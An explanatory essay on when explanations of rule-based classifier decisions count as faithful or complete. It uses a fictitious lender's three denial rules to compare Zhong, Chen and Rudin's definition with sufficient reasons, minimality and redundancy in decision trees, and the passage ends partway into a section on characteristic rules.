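# Faithful but incomplete explanations of rule-based decisions

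## What is a rule-based classifier, and what does explaining one of its decisions involve?

A rule-based classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes by checking them against written rules. A lender's model might contain the rule "deny if income is below 5K". A hospital's model might flag lung cancer in any smoker aged 50 or over who has a respiratory illness. Programmers wrote such rules by hand for the expert systems of the 1970s, and algorithms can now find them in data. Rule-based models have long been used for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, mainly because anyone who can read the rules can see how the model reached a decision.

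Readable rules also seem to let us explain a decision by pointing to the rule that the person met, but it is less obvious whether the explainer must state that rule exactly. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, hold that a lender whose rule is "income below 5K" still gives a faithful explanation if it tells a rejected applicant "income below 5K and age at most 20", even if it leaves out other reasons. Judging that claim requires a few terms and one worked example.

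### Conditions, rules and decision sets

A condition is a yes-or-no test on one feature of a case, such as "income below 5K" or "unemployed". Numerical features are turned into conditions by choosing thresholds, so each case can be described by a row of yes-or-no answers. A rule is a set of conditions that together trigger a decision, and a case satisfies the rule if it meets all of them.

A decision set is an unordered collection of rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-label version in which the model gives the positive label to any case that satisfies at least one rule. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or an "or" of "ands". In lending, the positive label is denial, because the rules describe the people to turn down. Everybody else gets the loan by default.

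The lender that serves as the example from here on is fictitious, and so are its figures. It has three rules, with 5K standing for 5,000 in the local currency:

deny if (income below 5K) OR (unemployed AND savings below 5K) OR (three or more missed payments)

The lender's three rules are R1, R2 and R3. Of 1,000 past applicants, R1 matches 200. R2 matches 150, but 60 of those also match R1, so R2 adds only 90 denials. R3 adds another 60. The lender therefore denies 350 applicants and approves 650.

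| Rule | Conditions | Denials it adds | Of these, aged 20 or under |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | income below 5K | 200 | 40 |
| R2 | unemployed and savings below 5K | 90 | 15 |
| R3 | three or more missed payments | 60 | 5 |
| Total | | 350 | 60 |

None of the rules uses age. Yet the lender denies 60 of the 100 applicants who are 20 or younger, compared with 290 of the 900 older ones (32%). Age correlates with denial because young applicants in this example more often have low incomes or little savings.

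The decision to be explained is about one new applicant. She is 19 and unemployed, has an income of 4K and savings of 2K, and has missed no payments. She satisfies both R1 and R2, and either rule alone would have been enough for the decision.

Each rule in a decision set applies independently of the others. In a decision list, which is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, the third rule applies only to cases that failed the first two, so its full condition includes more than its text states. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) reports that people working from decision sets answered multiple-choice questions about the model 17% more accurately and 22% faster than people working from decision lists. The paper's decision sets handle several classes at once (lung cancer, depression, diabetes), so two satisfied rules can assign different classes, and the model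 needs a way to break ties. The lender's rules can't conflict in this way because they all lead to denial, and an applicant who satisfies two of them is denied for two reasons.

A decision tree asks its questions in sequence and reaches a verdict at the end of each branch. Here is a tree that makes the same decisions as R1 and R2 (leaving R3 aside to keep it short):

- Income below 5K?
  - Yes: deny.
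  - No: unemployed?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes: savings below 5K?
      - Yes: deny.
      - No: approve.

To turn it into a decision set, write down every path that ends in "deny" and join the paths with "or":

(income below 5K) OR (income at least 5K AND unemployed AND savings below 5K)

The method works for any tree, and a decision list can be converted too, but the resulting rules can contain unnecessary conditions. For example, removing "income at least 5K" from the second path gives R2, and the model still denies the same 290 people. So two decision sets can agree on every applicant even though their rules are written differently. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) show in *No silver bullet* that paths in decision trees can contain any number of unnecessary conditions, and they conclude that even models considered readable need a further step of explanation.

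Real lenders often score applicants instead of listing rules. According to Zhong and colleagues, the most common models for financial risk are sparse additive models, which add up points for each feature. If the points change only at fixed thresholds, a lender can convert the score into a decision set, so the example is more realistic than it looks.

When an algorithm learns the rules, its designer has to decide how many to allow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sets the goal of minimising the share of past cases that the model gets wrong plus a penalty of λ times the model's size, which keeps the model short enough to read. With λ at 0.01, an extra term is justified only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

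### Coverage and precision

Two numbers describe how far a rule or an explanation reaches and how dependable it is.

A rule's coverage is the number of cases that meet all its conditions, or the share of denied cases that do. R1 covers 200 applicants, which is 57% of the 350 denials, and R2 covers 150, or 43%. These shares overlap because 60 people satisfy both rules. Adding a condition never raises coverage and usually lowers it. For example, "income below 5K" covers 200 people, but "income below 5K and age at most 20" covers only 40.

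An explanation's precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions for which the model makes the decision being explained. Every rule in a decision set has a precision of 100%, since the lender denies everyone who satisfies one. The explanation "denied because age is at most 20" has a precision of 60%, because the lender denied 60 of the 100 past applicants aged 20 or under.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the formal version. Let f be the model, x the case to explain and A a set of conditions that x meets. Then

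precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a case z drawn at random from those that meet A

coverage(A) = the probability that a randomly drawn case meets A

Their coverage is a share of all cases, so R1 would score 20%, compared with 57% when coverage is a share of denials. Precision in this sense compares an explanation only with the model's decisions, so it does not measure whether the lender's rules are good. R1's precision would still be 100% even if half the people it excludes would have repaid their loans.

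### The model's own rules, or an approximation of it

With a decision set, the lender can explain a denial by finding the rules the applicant satisfies and reporting one of them. It could tell the 19-year-old "your income is below 5K", or "you are unemployed and your savings are below 5K". Rudin argues for this approach using a credit model of the same form, in which one rule denies a loan to applicants with a short credit history and a bad past trade. Such a model could have hundreds of rules, but a rejected client would need to see only one, because that rule is enough for the denial whatever else is in her file. Approvals are harder to explain briefly, because the lender would have to report that the applicant satisfied none of the rules. Rudin and Zhong et al. both assume that only denials need reasons.

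Many models do not allow this. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to follow or if it is proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain a black box by building a simpler model afterwards that imitates it.

The anchors algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, starts with an empty rule, which fits every case, and tries adding conditions that are true of the case at hand. For each candidate rule, it generates other cases that meet the same conditions, runs the black box on them and counts how often the decision stays the same. It keeps the condition that gives the highest estimated precision and repeats the process until the rule's precision very likely exceeds a threshold, which is 95% in their examples. If several rules qualify, it picks the one that covers the most cases. When applied to a model of 400 decision trees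 that predicted which loans would go bad, it returned the rule "FICO score at most 649" (FICO is the common American credit score), which nobody could have read off the trees themselves.

A rule of this kind looks just like R1 on the page. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) fits whole decision sets to a black box to describe its behaviour. A decision set may therefore be the model itself or an approximation of another model, and an applicant who receives one rule in a letter cannot tell which.

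Rudin objects to approximating a black box partly because an approximation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and a person reading an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones. If the approximation always agreed, she adds, it could replace the black box. This argument is strongest against approximations of a whole model, because a rule that covers only a small region can have perfect precision there without replacing the model.

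Her other objection applies even when an explanation's predictions all match the model's. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data that Rudin has worked with, so an approximation could predict the black box's output fairly well from race and report "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That would be false, because the black box does not use race. Rudin suspects that ProPublica, a news organisation, made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted its own model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and said that COMPAS depended on race. She cannot check, because the formula is secret. Someone who studied the fictitious lender from outside could make the same mistake with age.

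In the plain sense, an explanation is faithful if it is true to how the model decides. Predicting what the model decides is not enough. Usage varies, though. Ribeiro and colleagues call their anchors faithful because they have high precision. Zhong and colleagues want an explanation to give the reasoning that the model actually used, and their formal definition ties it to a rule that the case satisfies.

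Applicants already receive the weaker sort of explanation. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the notices that may accompany a credit score. The same consumer may be praised in one notice for keeping credit usage under 30%, with the comment that lower is better, and warned in another that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The two notices are compatible, since a person can open more accounts and borrow little on each. But she cannot work out whether to do so without knowing how the score combines the two facts, which the notices leave out.

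### Reasons owed and models kept secret

If rule-based models automatically come with faithful explanations, it makes sense to use them, as Rudin advises. She says the main obstacle is commercial. A company that charges for each prediction loses its income once customers can do the calculation themselves, which happens sooner with a simpler model. A sparse proprietary model is easy to reverse-engineer, so its owner has a reason to make it more complicated than the task requires.

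People who are denied a loan, on the other hand, have a strong claim to an explanation. American and European law gives them some right to reasons. Zhong and colleagues note that an applicant can use those reasons to check that her data were correct, appeal if the logic looks faulty, consider legal action or improve her position before she applies again. All of these uses require an explanation that is faithful to the model.

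Yet each true explanation reveals part of the model. When the lender tells the 19-year-old that it denied her because her income is below 5K, she learns that it would deny everyone with an income that low, a group that made up 200 of its last 1,000 applicants. Three rejected applicants who each received a different rule could combine their explanations to recover the entire model. A competitor could do this faster by submitting made-up applications. This is called model extraction, in which an outsider builds a close copy of a model from its answers to queries. Zhong and colleagues fear that companies that cannot guard against this will keep using black boxes and give unfaithful explanations.

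In 2018 Rudin challenged the secrecy itself. She raised the possibility of banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and suggested paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. Chen, Rudin and colleagues later designed a lending system for a future in which models are no longer secret. In their 2025 paper, Zhong, Chen and Rudin accept secrecy as a condition of doing business and look for explanations that satisfy the applicant's claim while revealing as little as possible. For the 19-year-old, the explanation "income below 5K and age at most 20" would reveal the outcomes of 40 past applicants instead of 200. Both conditions are true of her, and everyone who meets them is denied, but the lender has no rule about age.

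## When is an explanation faithful, and when is it complete?

Zhong and colleagues define a faithful explanation by comparing two sets of conditions: the explanation itself, e, and a rule of the model that the case satisfies, f_r. Their Definition 1 applies to any case q that receives the positive label:

e is a faithful explanation for q if f_r ⊆ e

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", so every condition of the rule must appear in the explanation. The explanation may list other conditions, and it need not mention a second rule that q also satisfies.

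For the 19-year-old applicant, the lender can take R1 as f_r. R1's only condition is "income below 5K". The explanation "income below 5K and age at most 20" contains that condition, so it is faithful. "Unemployed, savings below 5K and no missed payments" is also faithful, because it contains R2. Having no missed payments counts in her favour, but the definition still allows the lender to include it in an explanation of why it rejected her.

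Read literally, Definition 1 counts "income below 5K and age over 60" as a faithful explanation for the 19-year-old applicant, because it contains R1. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem in their method for building explanations, which starts with the conditions of the satisfied rule and adds only conditions that q meets. A faithful explanation must therefore contain every condition of some rule that the case satisfies, and everything in it must be true of the case.

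A faithful explanation always has a precision of 100%, because anyone who meets all its conditions also satisfies the rule inside it. The rule alone guarantees this, regardless of the added conditions. "Age at most 20" is true of the applicant, but on its own it is an unfaithful explanation because it contains none of the lender's rules. It is also unreliable, with a precision of only 60%.

### Why a longer explanation can reveal less

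Zhong and colleagues describe "income below 5K and age at most 20" as an explanation that "reveals only part of the model's original rule". This description sounds wrong at first, because the explanation contains the whole rule plus an extra condition.

The description makes sense if we think of a rule as the group of people it covers. The explanation reveals how the lender treats 40 of the 200 past applicants in R1's group. It doesn't reveal what happens to the other 160, older applicants whom the lender denied under the same rule. The explanation includes the rule's full wording, but its region, the set of cases whose outcome it discloses, is only part of the group the rule covers. This is a narrowed explanation, while a full-rule explanation states the rule exactly as it appears in the model.

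Adding a condition doesn't always shrink the region. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) study linked features, where one condition can follow from another. In their example, only women can be pregnant, so adding "is a woman" to "is pregnant" excludes nobody. Similarly, adding "income below 10K" to R1 would leave its coverage at 200.

Leaving conditions out usually makes the region larger. Suppose the lender took R2 and told the applicant only that she was unemployed, without mentioning savings. This truncated explanation covers everyone without a job. One of them might have 50K in the bank, a rental income of 10K and a clean payment record, and the lender would approve him. A truncated explanation can therefore be false as a statement about the model even though it is true of the applicant.

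*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example from a small model that sorts animals into classes. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchors algorithm explained this by four facts: the viper has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth (as the dataset codes it), and has no fins. A toad in the dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The researchers computed an explanation that holds for every possible animal, and it had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

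Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation optimistic if it fails for some of the cases it covers, and pessimistic if it includes conditions it does not need. Their software repairs optimistic explanations and trims pessimistic ones. Zhong and colleagues deliberately include unnecessary conditions.

### Two kinds of incompleteness

According to Zhong and colleagues, a faithful explanation does not have to be complete. It may give one reason for the decision when there are several. The 19-year-old satisfies both R1 and R2, and the lender only has to name one of them. They would have the lender add a notice that there may be other reasons, so that she doesn't mistake the explanation for a full list.

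A narrowed explanation is incomplete in a different way, because it covers only part of one rule's region. Either kind of incompleteness can occur without the other. If the lender tells the 19-year-old "income below 5K", it has stated R1 in full but left out R2. Another 19-year-old, with a job, an income of 4K and no missed payments, satisfies only R1. If the lender tells him "income below 5K and age at most 20", it has given the only reason there was, but it has disclosed the outcome for just a fifth of the people R1 covers. The notice about other reasons doesn't correct this, because he has no other reasons and can't learn from the notice that R1 also applies to people over 20.

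Zhong and colleagues also use "incomplete" in a looser sense, for explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score features by their importance. These explanations may name a few important variables without showing how the model uses them. A narrowed explanation is complete in this sense, since it states a definite combination of conditions that leads to denial. They may mean this sense when they write that high-stakes domains "should require complete and faithful explanations", because the remark is otherwise hard to reconcile with a definition that lets the lender leave reasons out.

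Even an explanation that mentions both R1 and R2 can be incomplete, depending on how it joins them. Suppose the lender says that it denies people with "income below 5K and unemployed and savings below 5K". This includes every condition of both rules, but only 60 past applicants met all three. If the lender puts "or" between the two rules, the explanation covers 290. Cooper and Amgoud use a classifier with the same structure, which answers yes if at least one of two features is present. For a case that has both features, either feature alone guarantees the answer, and so does the pair, but the pair covers fewer cases.

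### Sufficient reasons and the complete reason

To judge whether an explanation is complete, we need a way to identify all the reasons for a decision. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) provides one for any classifier with yes-or-no features, whether or not it was written as rules. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, so removing any fact from the set would destroy the guarantee. The complete reason is the disjunction ("or") of all the sufficient reasons.

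Their example is a college admissions classifier. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: they have applied before, have high grades, or have work experience.

Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. The classifier admits him, and there are two sufficient reasons:

- He passed the exam and has applied before.
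- He passed the exam and has work experience.

The complete reason for admitting Greg is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience. Susan also passed the exam. She is a first-time applicant with high grades and no work experience, so the only sufficient reason for admitting her is that she passed the exam and has high grades. Neither applicant satisfies the other's complete reason, so the classifier admitted them for different reasons.

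Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. The classifier admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades, but the decision on Greg has more than one sufficient reason, so they would not use "because" for it. The same is true of the decision on the 19-year-old. Under their usage, the lender could not say that it denied her because her income is below 5K, although Definition 1 counts "income below 5K" as a faithful explanation.

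Her sufficient reasons are R1 and R2, so the complete reason for denying her is:

(income below 5K) OR (unemployed AND savings below 5K)

This covers 290 of the 350 denials. The lender denied the other 60 applicants under R3 alone, and a theorem of Darwiche and Hirth shows why it does not cover them. If a model makes the same decision about another person who does not meet the applicant's complete reason, none of that person's sufficient reasons is true of the applicant. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) describes the complete reason as the most general abstraction of a case that justifies the decision. A broader condition that still guaranteed denial would include reasons that do not apply to her, and a narrower one would leave out part of what does.

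The complete reason also shows which facts the decision depends on. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes an applicant, Luna, whom a different admissions classifier accepts. The decision has four sufficient reasons of three facts each, and all four include that she comes from a rich hometown. Without that fact, the classifier would reject her. Someone who saw only one of the reasons could not tell that, of its three facts, only the hometown was indispensable.

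Darwiche and Ji also extract what they call necessary reasons, which correspond to explanations of what would have to change for the decision to be different. To find them for the 19-year-old, rewrite her complete reason as an "and" of "ors":

(income below 5K OR unemployed) AND (income below 5K OR savings below 5K)

The lender will approve her if either bracket becomes false, provided that her payment record stays clean. She has to raise her income to at least 5K and find a job to make the first bracket false, or raise both her income and her savings to at least 5K to make the second false. She could not work this out from either R1 or R2 alone.

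### When rules and sufficient reasons differ

The fictitious lender's rules happen to be sufficient reasons for the people who satisfy them, but this is not true of every model. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) proves that a satisfied rule guarantees the decision if it never applies to the same case as a rule for a different class. The satisfied rule is also a sufficient reason if no rules in the model conflict in this way and it has no redundant conditions.

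Redundant conditions are common in decision trees. Siala and colleagues examined 196 classification trees built with scikit-learn, a standard software library. In 175 of them, they found conditions that were redundant because every case the condition excluded got the same decision through other paths. On average, a third of the conditions in those trees were redundant. Another 21 trees exceeded the one-hour time limit. So an explanation that quotes a path from a tree word for word may contain more conditions than the decision needs.

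This makes faithfulness under Definition 1 depend, awkwardly, on how the owner writes the model down. Suppose the lender uses the decision tree from the previous section, where the second path to denial includes the unnecessary condition "income at least 5K". An applicant with an income of 6K follows this path, and the lender tells her "unemployed and savings below 5K". The explanation is a sufficient reason with perfect precision, but it is not faithful because it leaves out a condition of the path. If the lender had written the same policy as R1 and R2, the same explanation would be faithful. Zhong and colleagues rely on the owner's freedom to rewrite the model when they defend the definition.

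A sufficient reason can also combine conditions from different rules. Darwiche and Hirth give a formula with this property, and a second invented lender shows how it works:

deny if (renting AND income below 5K) OR (not renting AND three or more missed payments)

Suppose a tenant has a low income and three missed payments. "Income below 5K and three or more missed payments" guarantees denial, because one rule applies if the person rents and the other applies if not. Neither fact is enough without the other, so together they form a sufficient reason. But the explanation contains neither rule in full, and Definition 1 excludes it. This exclusion is debatable, because the explanation is true and has no unnecessary conditions, even though no rule in the model tests those two facts together.

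In other cases the exclusion is clearly right. Cooper and Amgoud point out that links between features can produce explanations that are logically correct but superfluous. Suppose the state pays a certain benefit only to people with incomes below 5K. The first lender would then deny everyone who receives the benefit, so "receives the benefit" would have a precision of 100%, even though the lender's model doesn't use that feature. Definition 1 excludes this explanation because it contains no rule. This avoids reporting a mere correlate as the model's reason, a mistake Rudin warned about.

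This literature also covers narrowed explanations. A sufficient reason is also known as an abductive explanation, and Cooper and Amgoud call a set of facts a weak abductive explanation if it is true of the case and guarantees the decision, whether or not it is minimal. "Income below 5K and age at most 20" is a weak abductive explanation but not a sufficient reason, because income below 5K guarantees the decision by itself.

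### How much each explanation discloses

The lender's explanation to the 19-year-old could be anything from its whole model to a description that fits almost nobody else. The table ranks the options by the share of the 350 past denials each covers. The last row assumes that one past applicant had a record identical to hers.

| What the lender discloses | Past denials covered | Share of all denials |
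|---|---|---|
| The whole model (R1, R2 or R3) | 350 | 100% |
| The complete reason (R1 or R2) | 290 | 83% |
| R1 | 200 | 57% |
| R2 | 150 | 43% |
| R1 and R2 joined by "and" | 60 | 17% |
| R1 plus "age at most 20" | 40 | 11% |
| Her exact record | 1 | 0.3% |

Every row has a precision of 100%, so the rows are all true but differ in how much they disclose. The table omits "Age at most 20" because its precision is lower. It would cover 60 denials, as many as R1 and R2 joined by "and", but also 40 approvals.

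The first row goes beyond a complete explanation of her decision because it includes R3, which she does not satisfy. The second row is the complete explanation. Each row from R1 down is a single set of conditions that contains at least one of her rules, so each is faithful under Definition 1.

That includes the last row, since her exact record contains every condition of R1 and R2, along with everything else the lender knows about her. Zhong and colleagues mention an explanation like this, "people with exactly your credit history all had their loan applications denied", as an extreme case that avoids revealing the outcome for a whole region. Their method steers away from it by limiting the number of conditions the lender can add. The definition of faithfulness has no such limit, so a faithful explanation can tell the applicant almost nothing she did not already know from the denial.

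Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cover many cases or few. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) compares two sufficient reasons for the same decision and observes that the weaker one, which requires less of a case, conveys more information about the decision. Cooper and Amgoud similarly reject an explanation if another valid one covers all the same cases and more. Under their definition, R1 and R2 both qualify because neither covers everyone the other does. "Income below 5K and age at most 20" does not qualify, because R1 covers the same 40 people and 160 others. Zhong and colleagues look for the explanation with the lowest coverage, so they would choose this narrower explanation over R1.

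## Why should an explanation with added conditions count as faithful?

The lender's obvious motive for adding "age at most 20" to R1 doesn't make the resulting explanation faithful. Zhong and colleagues defend the added condition briefly, relying on the fact that an owner can rewrite a model without changing any of its decisions.

Take R1, "income below 5K", and replace it with two rules:

- R1a: income below 5K and age at most 20
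- R1b: income below 5K and age over 20

Anyone with an income below 5K satisfies exactly one of these rules, and nobody else satisfies either. R1a matches 40 past applicants and R1b matches the other 160. The rewritten model therefore denies the same 350 people, and it would treat every future applicant as the old model does. With A for the income condition and B for the age condition, the step is an elementary law of logic:

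(A AND B) OR (A AND not B) = A

Suppose the lender switches to the rewritten model. The 19-year-old satisfies R1a, so the lender can give her a full-rule explanation by quoting R1a word for word, as "income below 5K and age at most 20". The narrowed explanation of the old model has exactly the same wording. Zhong and colleagues hold that narrowing an explanation amounts to rewriting the model and then quoting it, and they wrote Definition 1 to leave owners this option.

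The same argument applies to conditions other than age. The lender may split a rule on any condition in its data, including conditions that none of its rules tests.

### The model in use and the rewritten model

The argument proves that the narrowed explanation is a rule of a model equivalent to the lender's. Whether that makes the explanation faithful depends on what we mean by "the model". If we mean only the list of who gets approved and who gets denied, the two models are the same, and a rule from either will do. But if we mean the written rules that the lender's program applies, the models are different, and the lender has explained its decision with a rule from the model it does not use.

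Zhong and colleagues write in their introduction that an explanation must reveal the reasoning process the model actually uses. This requirement favours the written rules. A program that applies R1 compares the applicant's income with 5K and never looks up her age. If the lender deleted the age column from its database, this program would still run, but one that applies R1a and R1b would fail.

The lender could reply by adopting the rewritten model. One model could serve every applicant, because rules in a decision set may overlap. The lender could keep R1, R2 and R3 and add each narrowed explanation it sends out as another rule. The added rules would change no decisions, because anyone who satisfies one of them already satisfies an older rule. Siala and colleagues call a rule redundant if removing it leaves an equivalent model, so all the added rules would be redundant.

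After a thousand letters, however, the lender might have a thousand such rules, and its decision set would no longer be short enough to read easily. Splitting R1 into R1a and R1b would also make the model larger without correcting any errors. This would worsen its score under Rudin's training objective, so an algorithm that minimises that objective would never choose R1a and R1b over R1.

It is still odd for faithfulness to depend on such a clerical change, since the applicant receives the same decision and the same letter whether the lender installs the longer rule list or only imagines it. Zhong and colleagues infer that the letter was acceptable all along. But if installing a padded list is a mere formality, one could instead conclude that a rule quoted from it is no better an explanation than the narrowed rule.

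### How far the splitting can go

If an owner may split a rule once, the owner may keep splitting it. Suppose the lender records only five yes-or-no facts: income below 5K, unemployed, savings below 5K, three or more missed payments, and age at most 20. Splitting R1 on the other four produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules, each of which describes a complete record. With 20 independent facts, there would be 2^19 rules, or more than half a million. The model would still make the same decisions, but the 19-year-old's explanation would be that the lender denies everybody with exactly her record.

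Each split is as valid as the one before it, so nothing in the argument requires the owner to stop splitting. The argument shows at most that a narrowed explanation is permissible, and sets no minimum for how much it must disclose. Zhong and colleagues limit the number of added conditions, but that sets no minimum either, because one unusual condition can shrink the group to a few people.

The same reasoning applies to models that Zhong and colleagues want lenders to avoid. Any classifier that uses a finite number of yes-or-no features, even a black box, is equivalent to a decision set with one rule for each record it denies. If quoting a rule from an equivalent model were enough, the owner of a neural network could faithfully explain every rejection by reading the applicant's record back to them, without knowing anything about how the network works.

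Definition 1 rules this out because it requires the explanation to contain one of the model's own rules, and a neural network has no written rules. But the argument for Definition 1 relies on treating equivalent models as interchangeable. Zhong and colleagues need this equivalence to cover R1a but not the record-by-record version of a black box, and the rule-splitting argument does not justify treating the two differently.

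### Where the definition is stricter than the argument

If any rule of any equivalent decision set is an acceptable explanation, then the acceptable explanations are exactly those that guarantee denial. If the lender denies everyone who meets a set of conditions, it can add that set as a redundant rule without changing any decision. Conversely, a rule in an equivalent decision set must guarantee denial, or the two models would disagree about somebody. The argument therefore leads to Cooper and Amgoud's weak abductive explanation.

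Definition 1 accepts fewer explanations than this. Suppose the lender has really replaced R1 with R1a and R1b, then tries to be more open with the 19-year-old by telling her "income below 5K". This explanation doesn't contain R1a, R1b or R2, so it is unfaithful under Definition 1. Yet everyone with an income that low is still denied a loan, and the explanation covers 200 past denials, while R1a covers 40.

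The table compares three explanations under the original and rewritten rules. The last column uses the rival standard of minimality, which requires that no condition can be removed without losing the guarantee.

| Rules in use | Explanation | Faithful under Definition 1 | Quotes a rule exactly | No removable condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | income below 5K | yes | yes | yes |
| R1, R2, R3 | income below 5K and age at most 20 | yes | no | no |
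| R1, R2, R3 | her exact record | yes | no | no |
| R1a, R1b, R2, R3 | income below 5K | no | no | yes |
| R1a, R1b, R2, R3 | income below 5K and age at most 20 | yes | yes | no |
| R1a, R1b, R2, R3 | her exact record | yes | no | no |

The rewriting changed nobody's decision, but it made the most informative of the three explanations unfaithful. A standard based on equivalence should give the same result before and after the rewriting, as in the last column.

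Definition 1 does have the practical advantage that an auditor with access to the rules can check it by comparing two lists of conditions. Checking whether a set of facts guarantees a decision is harder. Cooper and Amgoud note that this problem is co-NP-complete for classifiers in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The check is trivial for three short rules but may not be for a model with hundreds.

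### Minimality

Explaining a decision through an equivalent model is not suspicious in itself, and Darwiche and Hirth do it openly. They treat a classifier as a function that returns yes or no. The college admissions model in their examples began as a Bayesian network, which works with probabilities. An algorithm translated it into a decision diagram that makes the same decision about every applicant. They derive their explanations from the diagram and make no claim about the steps the network took.

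They differ from Zhong and colleagues in requiring a sufficient reason to be minimal. For each condition in the explanation, there must be a possible case that meets all the other conditions and receives a different decision. Cooper and Amgoud call this requirement irreducibility and list it among seven properties that a method of explanation should have.

"Income below 5K and age at most 20" fails the minimality test because the age condition is unnecessary. The applicant's exact record fails it too, so minimality limits which conditions can be added to an explanation, while rule-splitting sets no such limit.

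Cooper and Amgoud favor concise explanations because people can process only so much information. Another reason in the lender's case is that a minimal explanation identifies facts the guarantee depends on, while a longer one mixes them with unnecessary facts.

An explanation can also be widened by loosening a condition instead of removing it. The lender could tell the 19-year-old "income at most 4K", which is true of her and guarantees denial. This explanation is minimal by the removal test because the lender can't remove its only condition, but it conceals what happens to applicants who earn between 4K and 5K. Cooper and Amgoud's preference for wider coverage solves this problem, because "income below 5K" covers everyone that "income at most 4K" covers and more.

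All three of the fictitious lender's rules are sufficient reasons, so if explanations had to be minimal, the lender would usually reveal a complete rule in each letter. Zhong and colleagues reject that outcome because of its commercial consequences. This may be a good reason to want a weaker standard, but it differs from the reason that rule-splitting offers.

### Added conditions that nobody chose to add

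If minimality is the right standard, many ordinary explanations fail it too. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) examined the common belief that a decision tree explains itself because anyone can read off the path that led to the decision. They give the example of a physician reading such a path, where conditions that made no difference distract the physician from the crucial symptoms.

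Some of the added conditions come from the form of a decision tree. Imagine a lender that denies anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs. A tree checks the signs one at a time and denies the applicant at the first one it finds. If an applicant shows only the last sign checked, her path has ten conditions, nine for absent signs and one for the sign she shows, but the last condition alone guarantees denial. Izza and colleagues prove that any tree that computes a function like this exactly must contain such a path, whatever order it checks the signs in. A decision set could express the same policy as ten rules of one condition each, with no unnecessary conditions.

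They also measured how common the problem is by training trees on 67 public datasets with ITI, which builds and prunes trees incrementally, and Interpretable AI, a commercial tool that aims for readable trees. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of six. For each path, they checked whether only some of its features were enough to guarantee the prediction. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees contained unnecessary features.

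The results varied widely between datasets. The Interpretable AI tree for a lending dataset had 23 paths, and 73% of them contained unnecessary features. Those paths covered 80% of all possible cases, and on average a quarter of their features were unnecessary. The same program's tree for recognising handwritten digits had no paths with unnecessary features.

Even in trees designed to be as small as possible, many paths include unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues found them in 55% to 75% of the paths in published examples of these "optimal sparse" trees. One path tested five features when two were enough, which they confirmed by trying all eight combinations of the other three. Deep trees can be much worse. In one that ITI learned from thyroid data, a path had a length of 40, but five features guaranteed the result. Removing the unnecessary conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds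 for an Interpretable AI tree and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree, so a tree's owner can't cite computing time as a reason to leave them in.

Siala and colleagues describe two ways in which a condition can be redundant. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its own rule. In their example, only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so "age over 10" adds nothing to a rule that already requires a salary. A condition is globally redundant if the cases it excludes satisfy other rules for the same class. "Age at most 20" in R1a is globally redundant because every low-income applicant it excludes satisfies R1b. The rewriting that Zhong and colleagues imagine therefore deliberately adds a flaw that Siala and colleagues wrote software to find. If the owner followed Siala and colleagues' procedure and removed the age condition from R1a, the rule would become R1 again, and R1b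 would be redundant and could be deleted.

Their experiments suggest that accidental redundancy occurs mainly in trees. Besides the scikit-learn trees, 135 of 177 classification trees from Interpretable AI contained globally redundant conditions. They also tested Orange and Boomer, which learn rule sets directly. Of the sets they finished analysing, only 13 of 115 from Orange and 20 of 164 from Boomer contained such conditions, which made up less than 1% of the conditions in the affected sets. So an owner whose decision set comes from a tree can plausibly say that nobody intended the extra conditions, but this claim is much less plausible for rules that an algorithm learned directly.

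An accidental condition in a tree path also differs from an added one because the program checked it. If a lender uses a tree that tests age and quotes the whole path, it correctly describes what its program checked, even though the result did not affect the decision. When the fictitious lender adds "age at most 20" to R1, it cites a check that its program did not carry out. Minimality rejects both explanations, though only the tree path accurately describes the process.

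### The case for longer rules

Some researchers argue that longer rules are worth having. In *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones*, Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh distinguish discriminative rules, which use as few features as possible to separate one class from another, from characteristic rules, which are meant to capture everything the members of a class have in common.

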